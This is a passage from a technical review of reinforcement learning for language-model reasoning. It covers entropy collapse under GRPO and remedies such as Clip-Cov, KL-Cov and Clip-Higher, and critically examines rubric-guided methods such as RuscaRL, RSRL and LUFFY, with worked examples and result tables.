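ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp(a) log p(a) = −Cov(log p(a), Δz(a))

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely, and entropy then falls.

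The last step is to work out which logits rise. In basic policy-gradient training, the average update changes each logit by η × p(a) × A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the token's advantage. The probability appears because the model samples likely tokens more often, so they get more updates. The result is

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p(a), p(a)A(a))

In this example, a model chooses among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The learning rate is 1, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If only A earns a reward, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Multiplying each advantage by the token's probability gives logit changes of +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. If only C earns a reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, and the logit changes are −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09.

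| | Before | After rewarding A | After rewarding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.681 |
| Probability of B | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.205 |
| Probability of C | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The covariance formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.099 nats in the first case, and the exact fall is 0.102. In the second case, entropy rises by 0.032 nats by both the formula and the exact calculation. The fall is about three times as large as the rise, even though C's advantage is three times A's, because the model seldom samples C. The rise is also temporary. If training keeps rewarding C, it will eventually become the most likely token, and further training will then reduce entropy.

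Models tend to be right when they are confident, so the first case is more common. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on problems that the model usually solved, which suggests that training on easy problems reduces entropy fastest.

Training also penalises tokens. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, point out that penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy and penalising a likely one raises it. The boundary between likely and unlikely is roughly a probability of exp(−H), or 0.45 in the example. Jin and colleagues trained on one kind of update at a time. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they used only tokens with positive advantages and at 0.88 nats when they used only those with negative advantages, so rewarded tokens are the main cause of the collapse.

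### Limiting the tokens with the highest covariance

Very few tokens account for most of the effect. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance by subtracting the batch average from its log-probability and from its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the contribution averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

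Two proposed remedies change the update for only a small fraction of tokens. Clip-Cov randomly selects high-covariance tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and excludes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises changes in their probabilities, affecting the top 0.2% of tokens in the 7B model and the top 0.02% in the 32B model. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than the level at which it flattened out under GRPO.

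On Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov raised mean accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.2% to 51.6%, and Clip-Cov raised it to 50.6%. These are plain means of the published scores. The averages printed in the paper differ by up to 1.3 points. Two thirds of KL-Cov's gain came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 2.0 points for KL-Cov and 2.7 for Clip-Cov.

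Later tests on smaller models gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Clip-Cov beat GRPO by 1.7 points in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and by 1.4 points in tests by Hao and colleagues, but Jin and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. Clip-Cov did worse than GRPO by 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-14B. None of these groups tested a 32B model, where the original gains were largest.

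Clip-Cov also doesn't prevent every kind of failure. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7B run whose accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The model's responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every response was wrong, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

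### Asymmetric clipping

*DAPO*'s simpler remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of to 0.012. The difference compounds, so if ten batches in a row push the token to its limit, its probability reaches about 0.062 with the usual bound and 0.118 with the higher one.

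The upper bound mostly affects unlikely tokens in successful responses, because a small probability can easily grow by 20%. Reinforcing these tokens raises entropy. The lower bound mostly protects unlikely tokens in failed responses from losing even more probability. *DAPO* therefore loosens only the upper bound. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* confirms the pattern by removing each bound in turn. Entropy rose without the upper bound and fell without the lower one.

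Jin and colleagues measured how this affects performance, averaging results over the five mathematics benchmarks. With both clipping bounds at their usual distance of 0.2, final entropy was 0.018 nats, accuracy was 45.0% and pass@64 was 71.3%. Clip-Higher raised final entropy to 0.54 nats and pass@64 to 73.8%, but lowered accuracy by a percentage point. Loosening the lower bound instead reduced pass@64 to 67.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 68.4%.

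### Repeated updates and narrow training data

Jin and colleagues also varied how many updates the trainer makes from each batch. The final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. As updates increased, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 45.0%, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. With Clip-Higher, however, extra updates made entropy rise faster. Reusing a batch therefore seems to amplify the effect that the clipping settings already have on entropy.

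The range of training problems also affects entropy. The researchers grouped about 17,000 problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then trained on the 616 problems in the nine largest clusters. Entropy ended at 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 for the full set. They emphasise that the small set matched the full one on accuracy (45.1% against 44.1%), but its pass@64 was lower (69.6% against 74.4%). A random set of 616 problems gave an accuracy of 41.2%. Sets of 1,246 problems or more did nearly as well as the full set on both measures.

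### Entropy bonuses and explosions

The traditional way to keep entropy up is to reward it directly:

objective = usual objective + α × H

where α sets the size of the bonus. In classical reinforcement learning, as Taricco notes in a review of entropy methods, such a term encourages exploration and smooths the policy's improvement. It is much harder to use with language models. When Cui and colleagues tried it, values of α up to 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy over the other methods. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, 0.001 was enough to slow the collapse and 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. A setting that works in one run may therefore fail in another.

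The size of the vocabulary helps explain the explosion. A game might offer a dozen sensible moves, but a language model may choose among more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense at any given point. If a model is certain of the next token, giving one sensible alternative a probability of 4% adds about 0.17 nats of entropy. Spreading a probability of 1% evenly over 100,000 nonsense tokens adds about the same amount. The bonus rewards both changes equally, but the second puts an average of ten nonsense tokens into a 1,000-token solution. Once that makes every solution in a group wrong, all the advantages are zero and nothing counteracts the bonus. Entropy can then rise until the text is incoherent.

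Adjusting α during training reduces the risk. The bonus that kept entropy near its starting level in the test of the entropy law used an α that rose while entropy was below the target and fell while it was above. Jin and colleagues also proposed a version without a bonus, which gives tokens with positive advantages less weight whenever entropy drops below 0.2 nats. Its accuracy of 45.7% was the highest of their methods, but only 0.7 points above that of ordinary GRPO.

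A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point also stabilises entropy, but it lowered accuracy in experiments by Cui and colleagues.

### Why some remedies fail

According to Hao and colleagues, four factors determine how entropy changes: whether clipping blocks the update, the size and sign of the advantage, the probability of the token, and the entropy at that position. They argue that most remedies adjust only one or two of these. Clip-Higher, for example, lets more of the unlikely tokens gain probability but doesn't stop likely tokens from gaining too much.

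Some remedies can speed up the collapse. One popular remedy gives larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions, where the model is choosing between real alternatives. Entropy changes most at those positions, so larger advantages amplify the change in either direction, and once entropy starts to fall, it falls faster. Jin and colleagues found that one such method ended with slightly less entropy than ordinary GRPO, though its accuracy, 45.5%, was among the highest they recorded.

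Hao and colleagues also tested whether the covariance formula predicts the entropy change at individual tokens, and found correlations with the measured change of only 0.00 to 0.05 for three models. This weakens the case for choosing individual tokens by their covariance, but it doesn't contradict the original evidence, which compared averages over whole batches. Hao and colleagues' own formula, which uses all four factors, had correlations of about 0.4. That is much better, but still far from the "accurate" estimate they describe.

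The researchers used the formula to build STEER, which gives each token a weight between 0.7 and 1, with the lowest weights for tokens whose updates would change entropy most in either direction. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 45.7% for Clip-Cov. It also had the best average pass@k on the two AIME sets at k = 256, 512 and 1,024. A further experiment complicates the explanation. When the researchers removed almost all clipping, GRPO's entropy still collapsed, but its accuracy rose slightly to 44.9%.

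### Planning the fall, or starting higher

Some work from 2026 tries to schedule the fall in entropy. Chen, Shi and colleagues make the clipping bounds looser for less likely tokens. They loosen the upper bound in this way to raise entropy and the lower bound to reduce it. Their most successful schedule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. It reached a mean accuracy of 56.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for GRPO and 53.6% for Clip-Higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same schedule gained less than a point, while one that let entropy swing up and down gained 1.7 points.

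Another option is to raise entropy before reinforcement learning begins. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tune a smaller model on correct solutions from a stronger one, choosing solutions to which the smaller model assigns low probability. The full method also makes the smaller model's most confident wrong solutions less likely. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave an average pass@1 of 22.7% and a pass@k of 62.9%, with k = 128 on most benchmarks. Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with the full method raised these figures to 29.0% and 68.8%.

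Reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@k, by about one point with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 points with the full method, so the higher pass@k was present before reinforcement learning started. The teacher's solutions may have helped by adding new methods, with higher entropy as a side effect. The curriculum of Cai and colleagues similarly used a few dozen outside solutions before GRPO.

### How well entropy measures exploration

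If entropy measured exploration, models that kept more entropy should solve more problems when given many attempts. Jin and colleagues report both quantities for about twenty versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows six of these versions, with scores averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
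| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| GRPO without positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The two runs with almost no entropy have the lowest pass@64, so entropy collapse seems to be a useful warning. Above about 0.1 nats, more entropy brings no clear benefit. The highest-entropy run has four times the entropy of Clip-Cov but a lower pass@64. Small differences mean little, because one AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points.

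The correlation between entropy and pass@64 over the course of training was similarly mixed, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59 on the mathematics benchmarks but negative on LiveCodeBench and on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. Entropy and accuracy on LiveCodeBench had a correlation of −0.89, but accuracy could have risen for other reasons while entropy fell, so this doesn't show that low entropy makes a model better at programming.

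Other experiments lead to the same conclusion. One method in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model scored 71.0% on MATH500. *What Broke & Why*, Verma's collection of practical lessons, includes a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy came with useful improvement. Verma advises reading entropy alongside validation scores. Even Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the model's performance.

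Token entropy counts every choice equally, whether or not it matters. Suppose a 1,000-token proof has fifty places where the model is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "hence". These add 0.055 nats to the average entropy. A single 50/50 choice between algebra and geometry adds only 0.0007, though it determines the whole solution. A model could start to always choose algebra but still vary its connecting words, and its entropy would hardly change. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of word sequences in the responses, but that variety is also a measure of wording.

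A fall in entropy can also mean that the model has learned something. In the three-token example, a model that always picks the rewarded token has zero entropy at that position and has lost nothing useful. The fall is harmful when the model also loses alternatives it needs for other problems, but measuring entropy doesn't show which kind of fall has occurred.

### Measuring the variety of answers

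Semantic entropy ignores wording by grouping responses with the same meaning. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Cao, Bai and colleagues treat two mathematics solutions as equivalent if they reach the same final answer. They sample several solutions, add up the probabilities in each group, and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

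where P(C) is the share of the total probability that belongs to group C. If eight equally probable solutions split four, two and two among three answers, the semantic entropy is 1.04 nats. If all eight give the same answer, it is zero, however differently they are worded.

Weighting the groups by probability works poorly for long solutions. Suppose two 1,000-token solutions have average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.21 per token. Their total probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000, so the first would get nearly all the weight. Counting the solutions in each group avoids this.

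Cao and colleagues calculate semantic entropy once before training, to order the problems rather than to monitor exploration. They sort the problems from low to high entropy, assuming that a problem is harder when the model's answers disagree more. This order usually makes sense, but a problem that the model always gets wrong in the same way has a semantic entropy of zero and would count as easy. They combine the ordering with a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens, which is stronger for tokens with high covariance. The combination did better than other entropy methods on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

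Wu and colleagues used a similar measure, answer entropy, which was lower in DAPO-32B than in its base model although token entropy was higher. Measures that group solutions by final answer count an algebraic and a geometric solution with the same result as one, so a model could lose either method without changing the measure. They also give a very high score to a model that guesses at random.

Responses to open-ended tasks have no final answer to group them by, so a judge would have to decide which ones mean the same thing. A trainer could approximate this with less compute by grouping responses by which rubric criteria they meet. This would detect variety only in what the rubric covers.

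## How RuscaRL shows the model part of the rubric during practice

Keeping entropy up preserves the variety a model already has, but it doesn't supply better answers to learn from. A rubric can help because it describes a good answer before the model has written one. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) add some of the criteria to the prompt early in training and later remove them. They call the method Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning (RuscaRL), after scaffolding in educational psychology, in which a teacher helps with a task slightly beyond the learner's ability, then withdraws the help as the learner improves.

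### One rubric with two uses

In one HealthBench conversation, a user feels sick every few hours and vomits every time they try to eat. The rubric has ten criteria. An answer earns 7 points for asking about things like fever, medication and pregnancy, 6 for listing several possible causes, and 8 for recommending emergency services or going to hospital immediately. It loses 6 points for recommending emergency services without first asking for context or looking for warning signs.

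The reward is the answer's net points divided by the total positive points available, which is 45 here. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote an answer that earned 19 points and lost 6, for a reward of 13/45, or 0.29. After RuscaRL training, its answer earned all 45.

The same criteria also serve as a hint. The prompt lists some of the positive ones as points to include and some of the negative ones as points to avoid, with an instruction not to reveal that the model has seen them. The prompt for one rollout might include the criterion that rewards sending the user to hospital, while the prompt for another includes the one that penalises doing so too hastily. The judge scores both rollouts against the whole rubric.

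Putting the full rubric in the prompt raised the HealthBench score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 47.9 to 88.4, although Zhou and colleagues note that answers written with such hints may read less naturally.

### The schedule

In a group of G rollouts, rollout i sees this share of the criteria:

share = (G − i)/(G − 1) × 1/(1 + e^(125(t − 0.2)))

Here t is the fraction of training completed. The first factor varies the amount of hinting across the group, from the full amount for the first rollout to none for the last. The second is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 and passes one half at t = 0.2. The algorithm multiplies the share by the number of criteria in the rubric, rounds the result, and samples that many criteria. For a group of eight rollouts and a rubric with 12 criteria, the numbers are as follows.

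| Rollout | Share at the start | Criteria at the start | At 20% of training | At 22% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 86% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 71% | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 57% | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 43% | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 29% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 14% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RuscaRL stops showing the model the rubric almost all at once, although Zhou and colleagues describe the withdrawal as gradual. With a steepness of 125, the sigmoid falls from 90% to 10% within 3.5% of training, or about 12 of the roughly 350 steps. For the last three quarters of training, RuscaRL uses the rubric only as a reward.

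Giving the rollouts in a group different amounts of the rubric produces the differences in reward that GRPO needs. It also means that a rollout's advantage partly reflects how much of the rubric was in its prompt. Only the eighth rollout is written without any of the rubric, as at test time. Early in training, it will often get a negative advantage even if it is as good as anything the model can write unaided.

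The spread did better than giving the full rubric to all eight rollouts, to four of them, or to none. The sigmoid did better than constant hints and several slower declines. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming dependent on hints that stay too long. Moving the sigmoid's midpoint earlier or later, or making the curve steeper or flatter, lowered performance.

The best midpoint differs between models. The researchers used 0.1 for Qwen3-30B, 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.3 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.2 for the others. They split HealthBench's 5,000 conversations into 4,500 for training and 500 for testing, with no separate validation set. If they chose the midpoints by test score, RuscaRL would have a small advantage over methods without such a setting.

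### Updating as though there had been no hint

The model writes a hinted rollout with criteria in the prompt, but at test time it has to answer without them. Trainers can therefore calculate each probability in GRPO's importance ratio, current and earlier, with or without the hint. Zhou and colleagues compared three combinations on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Current probability | Earlier probability | Score on the 500 test conversations |
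|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Without hint | 56.4 |
| Without hint | With hint | 44.8 |
| With hint | With hint | 45.7 |

Suppose a hint about asking for context raises the probability of a token from 0.02 to 0.40, and the model writes that token. At the first update, the first combination gives a ratio of 0.02/0.02 = 1, so the token gets the full effect of its advantage. The second gives 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, so the upward push is a twentieth as strong if the rollout did well, and there is no downward push if it did badly, because the ratio is already below the clipping limit of 0.8. The third also has a ratio of 1, but it trains the model to follow hints, which it won't have at test time.

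Zhou and colleagues call the second combination the theoretically correct one and blame its low score on high variance. The example suggests a simpler reason, that the combination mostly ignores the tokens the hint contributed. It is also more biased than they state, because it corrects for each token's probability but not for the probability of the preceding text.

RuscaRL uses the top combination, which makes no correction and treats a hinted answer as if the model had written it unaided. This is close to having the model imitate its own best hinted answers, which raises the question of whether rubric guidance is a form of distillation. The same question applies to RGR-GRPO.

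Both rejected combinations scored at least 6 points below a model trained with the rubric reward and no hints (52.0), so whether hints help depends on this choice. The size of the gap is surprising because the three combinations are the same once the hints are gone. A difference that arose in the first 80 steps or so survived about 270 steps of equivalent training. Either early practice has a lasting effect or results vary a lot between training runs. The published standard deviations are mostly below one point, but the tables describe the repeats as evaluation runs, so these deviations may not capture variation in training.

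### Results

The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HealthBench-500 is the set of 500 test conversations, and LLMEval-Med is another set of open-ended medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams with answer keys.

| Training | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 | 56.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-4.1's answers | 38.3 | 52.6 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
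| Full rubric always in the prompt (MeRF) | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 52.4 |
| Rubric reward alone | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.5 |

On HealthBench-500, 28.6 of the 33 points gained come from the rubric reward and 4.4 from the hints. The hints account for about half of the gain on LLMEval-Med and add 1.2 and 0.2 points on the exams. The model seems to have learned to write more complete answers rather than to know more medicine, as one would expect from criteria about asking for context and listing causes.

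The hints helped more with two stronger models. They added 6.9 points on HealthBench-500 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 7.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which finished at 61.1. They helped less when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had first been trained to imitate GPT-4.1's answers, after which the rubric reward alone brought it to 55.5 and RuscaRL to 56.9. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, imitation followed by RuscaRL scored 1.1 points lower than imitation followed by the rubric reward alone. Perhaps these models had already learned from imitation what the hints would have taught them.

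Hints made less difference on non-medical tasks, for which GPT-4.1 wrote the training rubrics. They raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 2.4 points on WritingBench, 1.7 on the instruction-following test IFBench and 0.2 on another instruction-following test, but lowered its score on a creative writing benchmark by 0.2.

An earlier version of the paper reported 50.3 for RuscaRL and 41.2 for the rubric reward alone, a lead of 9.1 points. Both scores are higher in the final version, but the lead fell to 4.4 points because the rubric reward alone improved more. Improving it further might shrink the lead again.

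Zhou and colleagues also damaged the rubrics on purpose. When they removed half the criteria, RuscaRL scored 48.1 and the rubric reward alone scored 43.2, which were similar drops of 8.3 and 8.8 points. Contradictory criteria lowered RuscaRL's score more (7.1 points against 5.2). RuscaRL scored higher both with and without the damage, but these results don't quite support their conclusion that it is more robust to noisy rubrics.

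### What training and testing had in common

Qwen3-32B judged answers during training, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench-500 answers, so the headline score doesn't come from the model that supplied the reward. This is a better design than that of Gunjal and colleagues, who used one judge for both.

The training and test conversations otherwise have much in common. They come from one benchmark, with rubrics by the same group of physicians, and both judges used the same grading prompt. The rubric for the nauseous user includes criteria that fit many conversations, such as asking follow-up questions to reduce uncertainty. A model trained with thousands of these rubrics as hints and rewards can learn what HealthBench usually rewards. What it learns may well be good medical communication, but a higher HealthBench-500 score partly reflects familiarity with the benchmark.

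The choice of training judge mattered more than the hints. RuscaRL scored 56.4 with Qwen3-32B as the judge but only 48.9 with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, although the two judges agreed with human experts almost equally well. On 940 criteria, their Cohen's kappas (agreement beyond chance) were 0.76 and 0.74. Training with gpt-oss-120b, whose kappa was also 0.74, gave a score of 56.6. Agreement with experts on a fixed set of answers therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a judge works in training, unless these differences too are partly luck.

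### Entropy, diversity and novelty

Zhou and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that RuscaRL broadens exploration. One is that policy entropy rises early in training and then falls. The covariance formula of Cui and colleagues predicts such a rise, because hinted answers contain tokens to which the unhinted model assigns low probability, and rewarding those tokens raises entropy. As with any rise in entropy, some of it may come from more varied wording.

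The diversity measures compare 16 answers to the same question. One is based on Self-BLEU, which counts word sequences that the answers share. The other is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Both measures rise quickly under RuscaRL and then decline slowly. Diversity falls faster with the rubric reward alone, especially on the embedding measure. The embedding measure is better evidence of diversity than entropy, since embeddings depend less on exact wording.

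Novelty is meant to show whether the trained model writes things that its starting version would not have written. For an answer of L tokens, it is

novelty = (probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)^(1/L)

This is the average factor by which training raised each token's probability. The mean over 500 answers was 5,425 for RuscaRL and 1.75 for the rubric reward alone. But one answer, with a value of 2.6 million, accounts for 97% of RuscaRL's mean. Since the trained model's probabilities can't exceed 1, the starting model must have given that answer's tokens an average probability below 0.0000004. Picking tokens at random from its vocabulary of about 150,000 would give each one a higher probability than that. The value seems more likely to come from an unusual output or a numerical error than from a brilliant new answer.

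The medians are more informative, at 2.19 for RuscaRL and 1.46 for the rubric reward alone. So are the numbers of answers with a value above 2, which were 321 and 45 respectively. A value above 2 implies that the starting model's average token probability was below one half. RuscaRL moved the model further from its starting point than the rubric reward alone did. However, the measure can't separate new medical reasoning from a new layout, and it also rises when the model becomes more confident in text it would sometimes have written anyway.

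### Best-of-N and the judge's errors

The Best-of-N score is the comparison most like pass@k. Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 answers per question. RuscaRL scored higher than both the starting model and the rubric reward alone at N = 1, and also at N = 2,048. If Best-of-N worked like pass@k, this would contrast with the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, where base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts.

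The highest of many judge scores tends to be inflated, because it favors answers that the judge overrated. If the judge's errors are roughly normal, the top score among 2,048 equally good answers is too high by about 3.4 standard deviations of that error on average. Pass@k with unit tests has much less of this problem, because unit tests rarely pass a wrong program.

Rubric scores are quite vulnerable to this. Suppose each answer meets six of ten equally weighted criteria, for a correct score of 0.6, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of getting each verdict wrong. The chance that one answer scores 0.9 or more is only 0.2%, but the chance that at least one of 2,048 answers does is 98%. The Best-of-N score would make it look as if the model can write a nearly perfect answer, even though all of its answers are mediocre.

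Comparing models at the same N doesn't remove the problem if the judge's errors are larger for one of them, which may be the case here. To save money, the researchers computed the Best-of-N scores with Qwen3-32B, the same judge that supplied the reward during training. A trained model, unlike the starting model, may have learned to write answers that this judge overrates, and picking the best of 2,048 would select the most overrated ones. RuscaRL's lead over the rubric reward alone is more reliable, because both were trained against the same judge.

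An easy improvement would be to have Qwen3-32B pick the best answer and GPT-4.1 grade only that one. Qwen3-32B's errors in an answer's favor would then no longer count towards the score. Both models could still overrate the same kind of answer, so having a few physicians do the grading would be better still.

### Giving hints only where the model is weak

RuscaRL uses the same schedule for showing the rubric on every question, including those the model already answers well. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes deciding how to show it separately for each question. The paper's method, Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL), covers scientific questions.

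Before training, a DeepSeek model sorts the rubric criteria into six broad capabilities, such as explaining mechanisms or assessing evidence. Before every update, the policy writes four answers to each question without hints. The judge scores the answers by capability, and RSRL combines these scores with a running average from other questions, giving the new scores a weight of one third. It then selects the capability whose combined score falls furthest below a target of 0.75.

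Suppose all four answers score 0 on assessing evidence and the running average is 0.5. The combined estimate is then 0.33, 56% below the target. RSRL gives hints at full strength when the shortfall is at least 30% and all the relevant scores are zero. It gives them at half strength if the scores vary but at most a quarter are positive, and it gives none if the shortfall is 5% or less. RSRL repeats the diagnosis before each update, so hints stop when the model no longer needs them and can return if the model gets worse.

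The hints also work differently from RuscaRL's. At each token, RSRL calculates the next-token probabilities with a hint about the weak capability, with a neutral hint, and with no hint. It then shifts the unhinted probabilities slightly towards tokens that the specific hint favours more than the neutral one. Four of the eight rollouts get this treatment. Each rollout's update then has the weight

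weight = P / (½P + ½Q)

where P is the probability of the whole answer without the shift and Q its probability with it. If the shift makes an answer three times as likely, its weight is 0.5. RSRL thus makes the kind of correction that RuscaRL does without.

The drawback is that the hints have to be very weak. Small changes in token probability multiply over a long answer. If each token became 1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer would become about 21,000 times as likely, and its weight would be almost zero. RSRL avoids this by capping the strength of the hints. At the cap, a token that the hint favours by one standard deviation more than average becomes only about 1.8% more likely.

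### Results for RSRL

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 updates with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Gemma-4-31B-it graded all the tests below except GPQA-Diamond, which is not open-ended.

| Training | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA-Diamond | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.49 | 81.44 | 42.80 | 50.82 |
| Rubric reward alone | 69.37 | 84.02 | 45.20 | 54.93 |
| RuscaRL | 69.27 | 81.24 | 41.92 | 53.08 |
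| RSRL | 71.92 | 85.84 | 47.60 | 55.01 |

RuscaRL did no better than the rubric reward alone on any of the four tests, and on two of them it ended below the untrained model. This is the most direct outside check on the method, and the results are discouraging. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the rubric-only method standardised each criterion separately, while RuscaRL added up the criteria before standardising. Huang and colleagues also kept the midpoint at 0.2, although Zhou and colleagues had found that the best midpoint depends on the model. The run had only 100 updates, so the hints lasted little more than 20 updates.

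Hints probably contribute little to RSRL's own lead. In a test on 900 questions where the method had called for guidance, guided answers scored 0.0017 higher than unguided ones on the weak capability, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.0049 lower when the guidance strength was tripled and 0.0128 higher when it was quadrupled. The interval for the difference between the weakest and strongest settings includes zero.

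Yet removing the guidance lowered the average score on a set of 128 development questions from 55.40 to 48.37. It is hard to see how hints that barely change the answers could add 7 points. Without the guidance, RSRL also scored well below the rubric reward alone, which reached 54.31. Removing another component of RSRL, which gives extra credit to rollouts that do better on the weak capability, lowered the score almost as much, to 48.48. The two parts may only work together, but large differences between training runs would explain the figures just as well.

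RuscaRL scored higher than RSRL in an earlier comparison over 50 updates, averaging 51.2 against 50.3 across the six capabilities and scoring 44.9 against 42.3 on the weakest one. The ranking was reversed in the main runs of 100 updates, where RSRL scored 49.4 on the weakest capability and RuscaRL scored 45.2.

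## How RGR-GRPO revises the best attempt to meet the criteria it failed

RGR-GRPO has the model revise its best attempt after it finishes writing, whereas RuscaRL and RSRL help the model while it writes an answer. Bi, Liu and colleagues introduced RGR-GRPO in November 2025 in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*. They built it largely from the earlier methods LUFFY and Critique-GRPO.

### LUFFY: adding a stronger model's answer

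In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that trains a model on groups of eight solutions to each mathematics problem, seven of its own and one from DeepSeek-R1. They kept only DeepSeek-R1 solutions with the right answer, so the outside solution always gets a reward of 1. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's own solutions fail, the outside one gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the outside solution has no effect.

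The importance ratio for the outside solution should divide the model's probability for each token by DeepSeek-R1's probability for it. Yan and colleagues replace DeepSeek-R1's probability with 1, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. The ratio then equals p, the model's probability for the token. As a result, the model mostly learned tokens it already gave a high probability, rather than unfamiliar ones, and its entropy fell even faster than in ordinary training.

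The remedy is a shaping function, which replaces p with

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

Shaping changes how strongly an update raises the logit of a token in the outside solution. If the model gives the token probability p, the gradient with respect to its logit, per unit of advantage, is p(1 − p) without shaping and 0.1 × p(1 − p)/(p + 0.1)² with it. For a token in one of the model's own rollouts, the gradient at the first update is 1 − p.

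| Token's probability | Outside solution, no shaping | Outside solution, with shaping | Model's own rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

Without shaping, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets about 25 times the push of one with a probability of 0.01. With shaping, the less likely token gets slightly more. But the push is still much weaker than for the model's own rollouts. It is a quarter as strong at a probability of 0.1 and only 1% as strong at 0.001. RuscaRL would give such a token the full push because it treats a guided answer as if the model had written it unaided.

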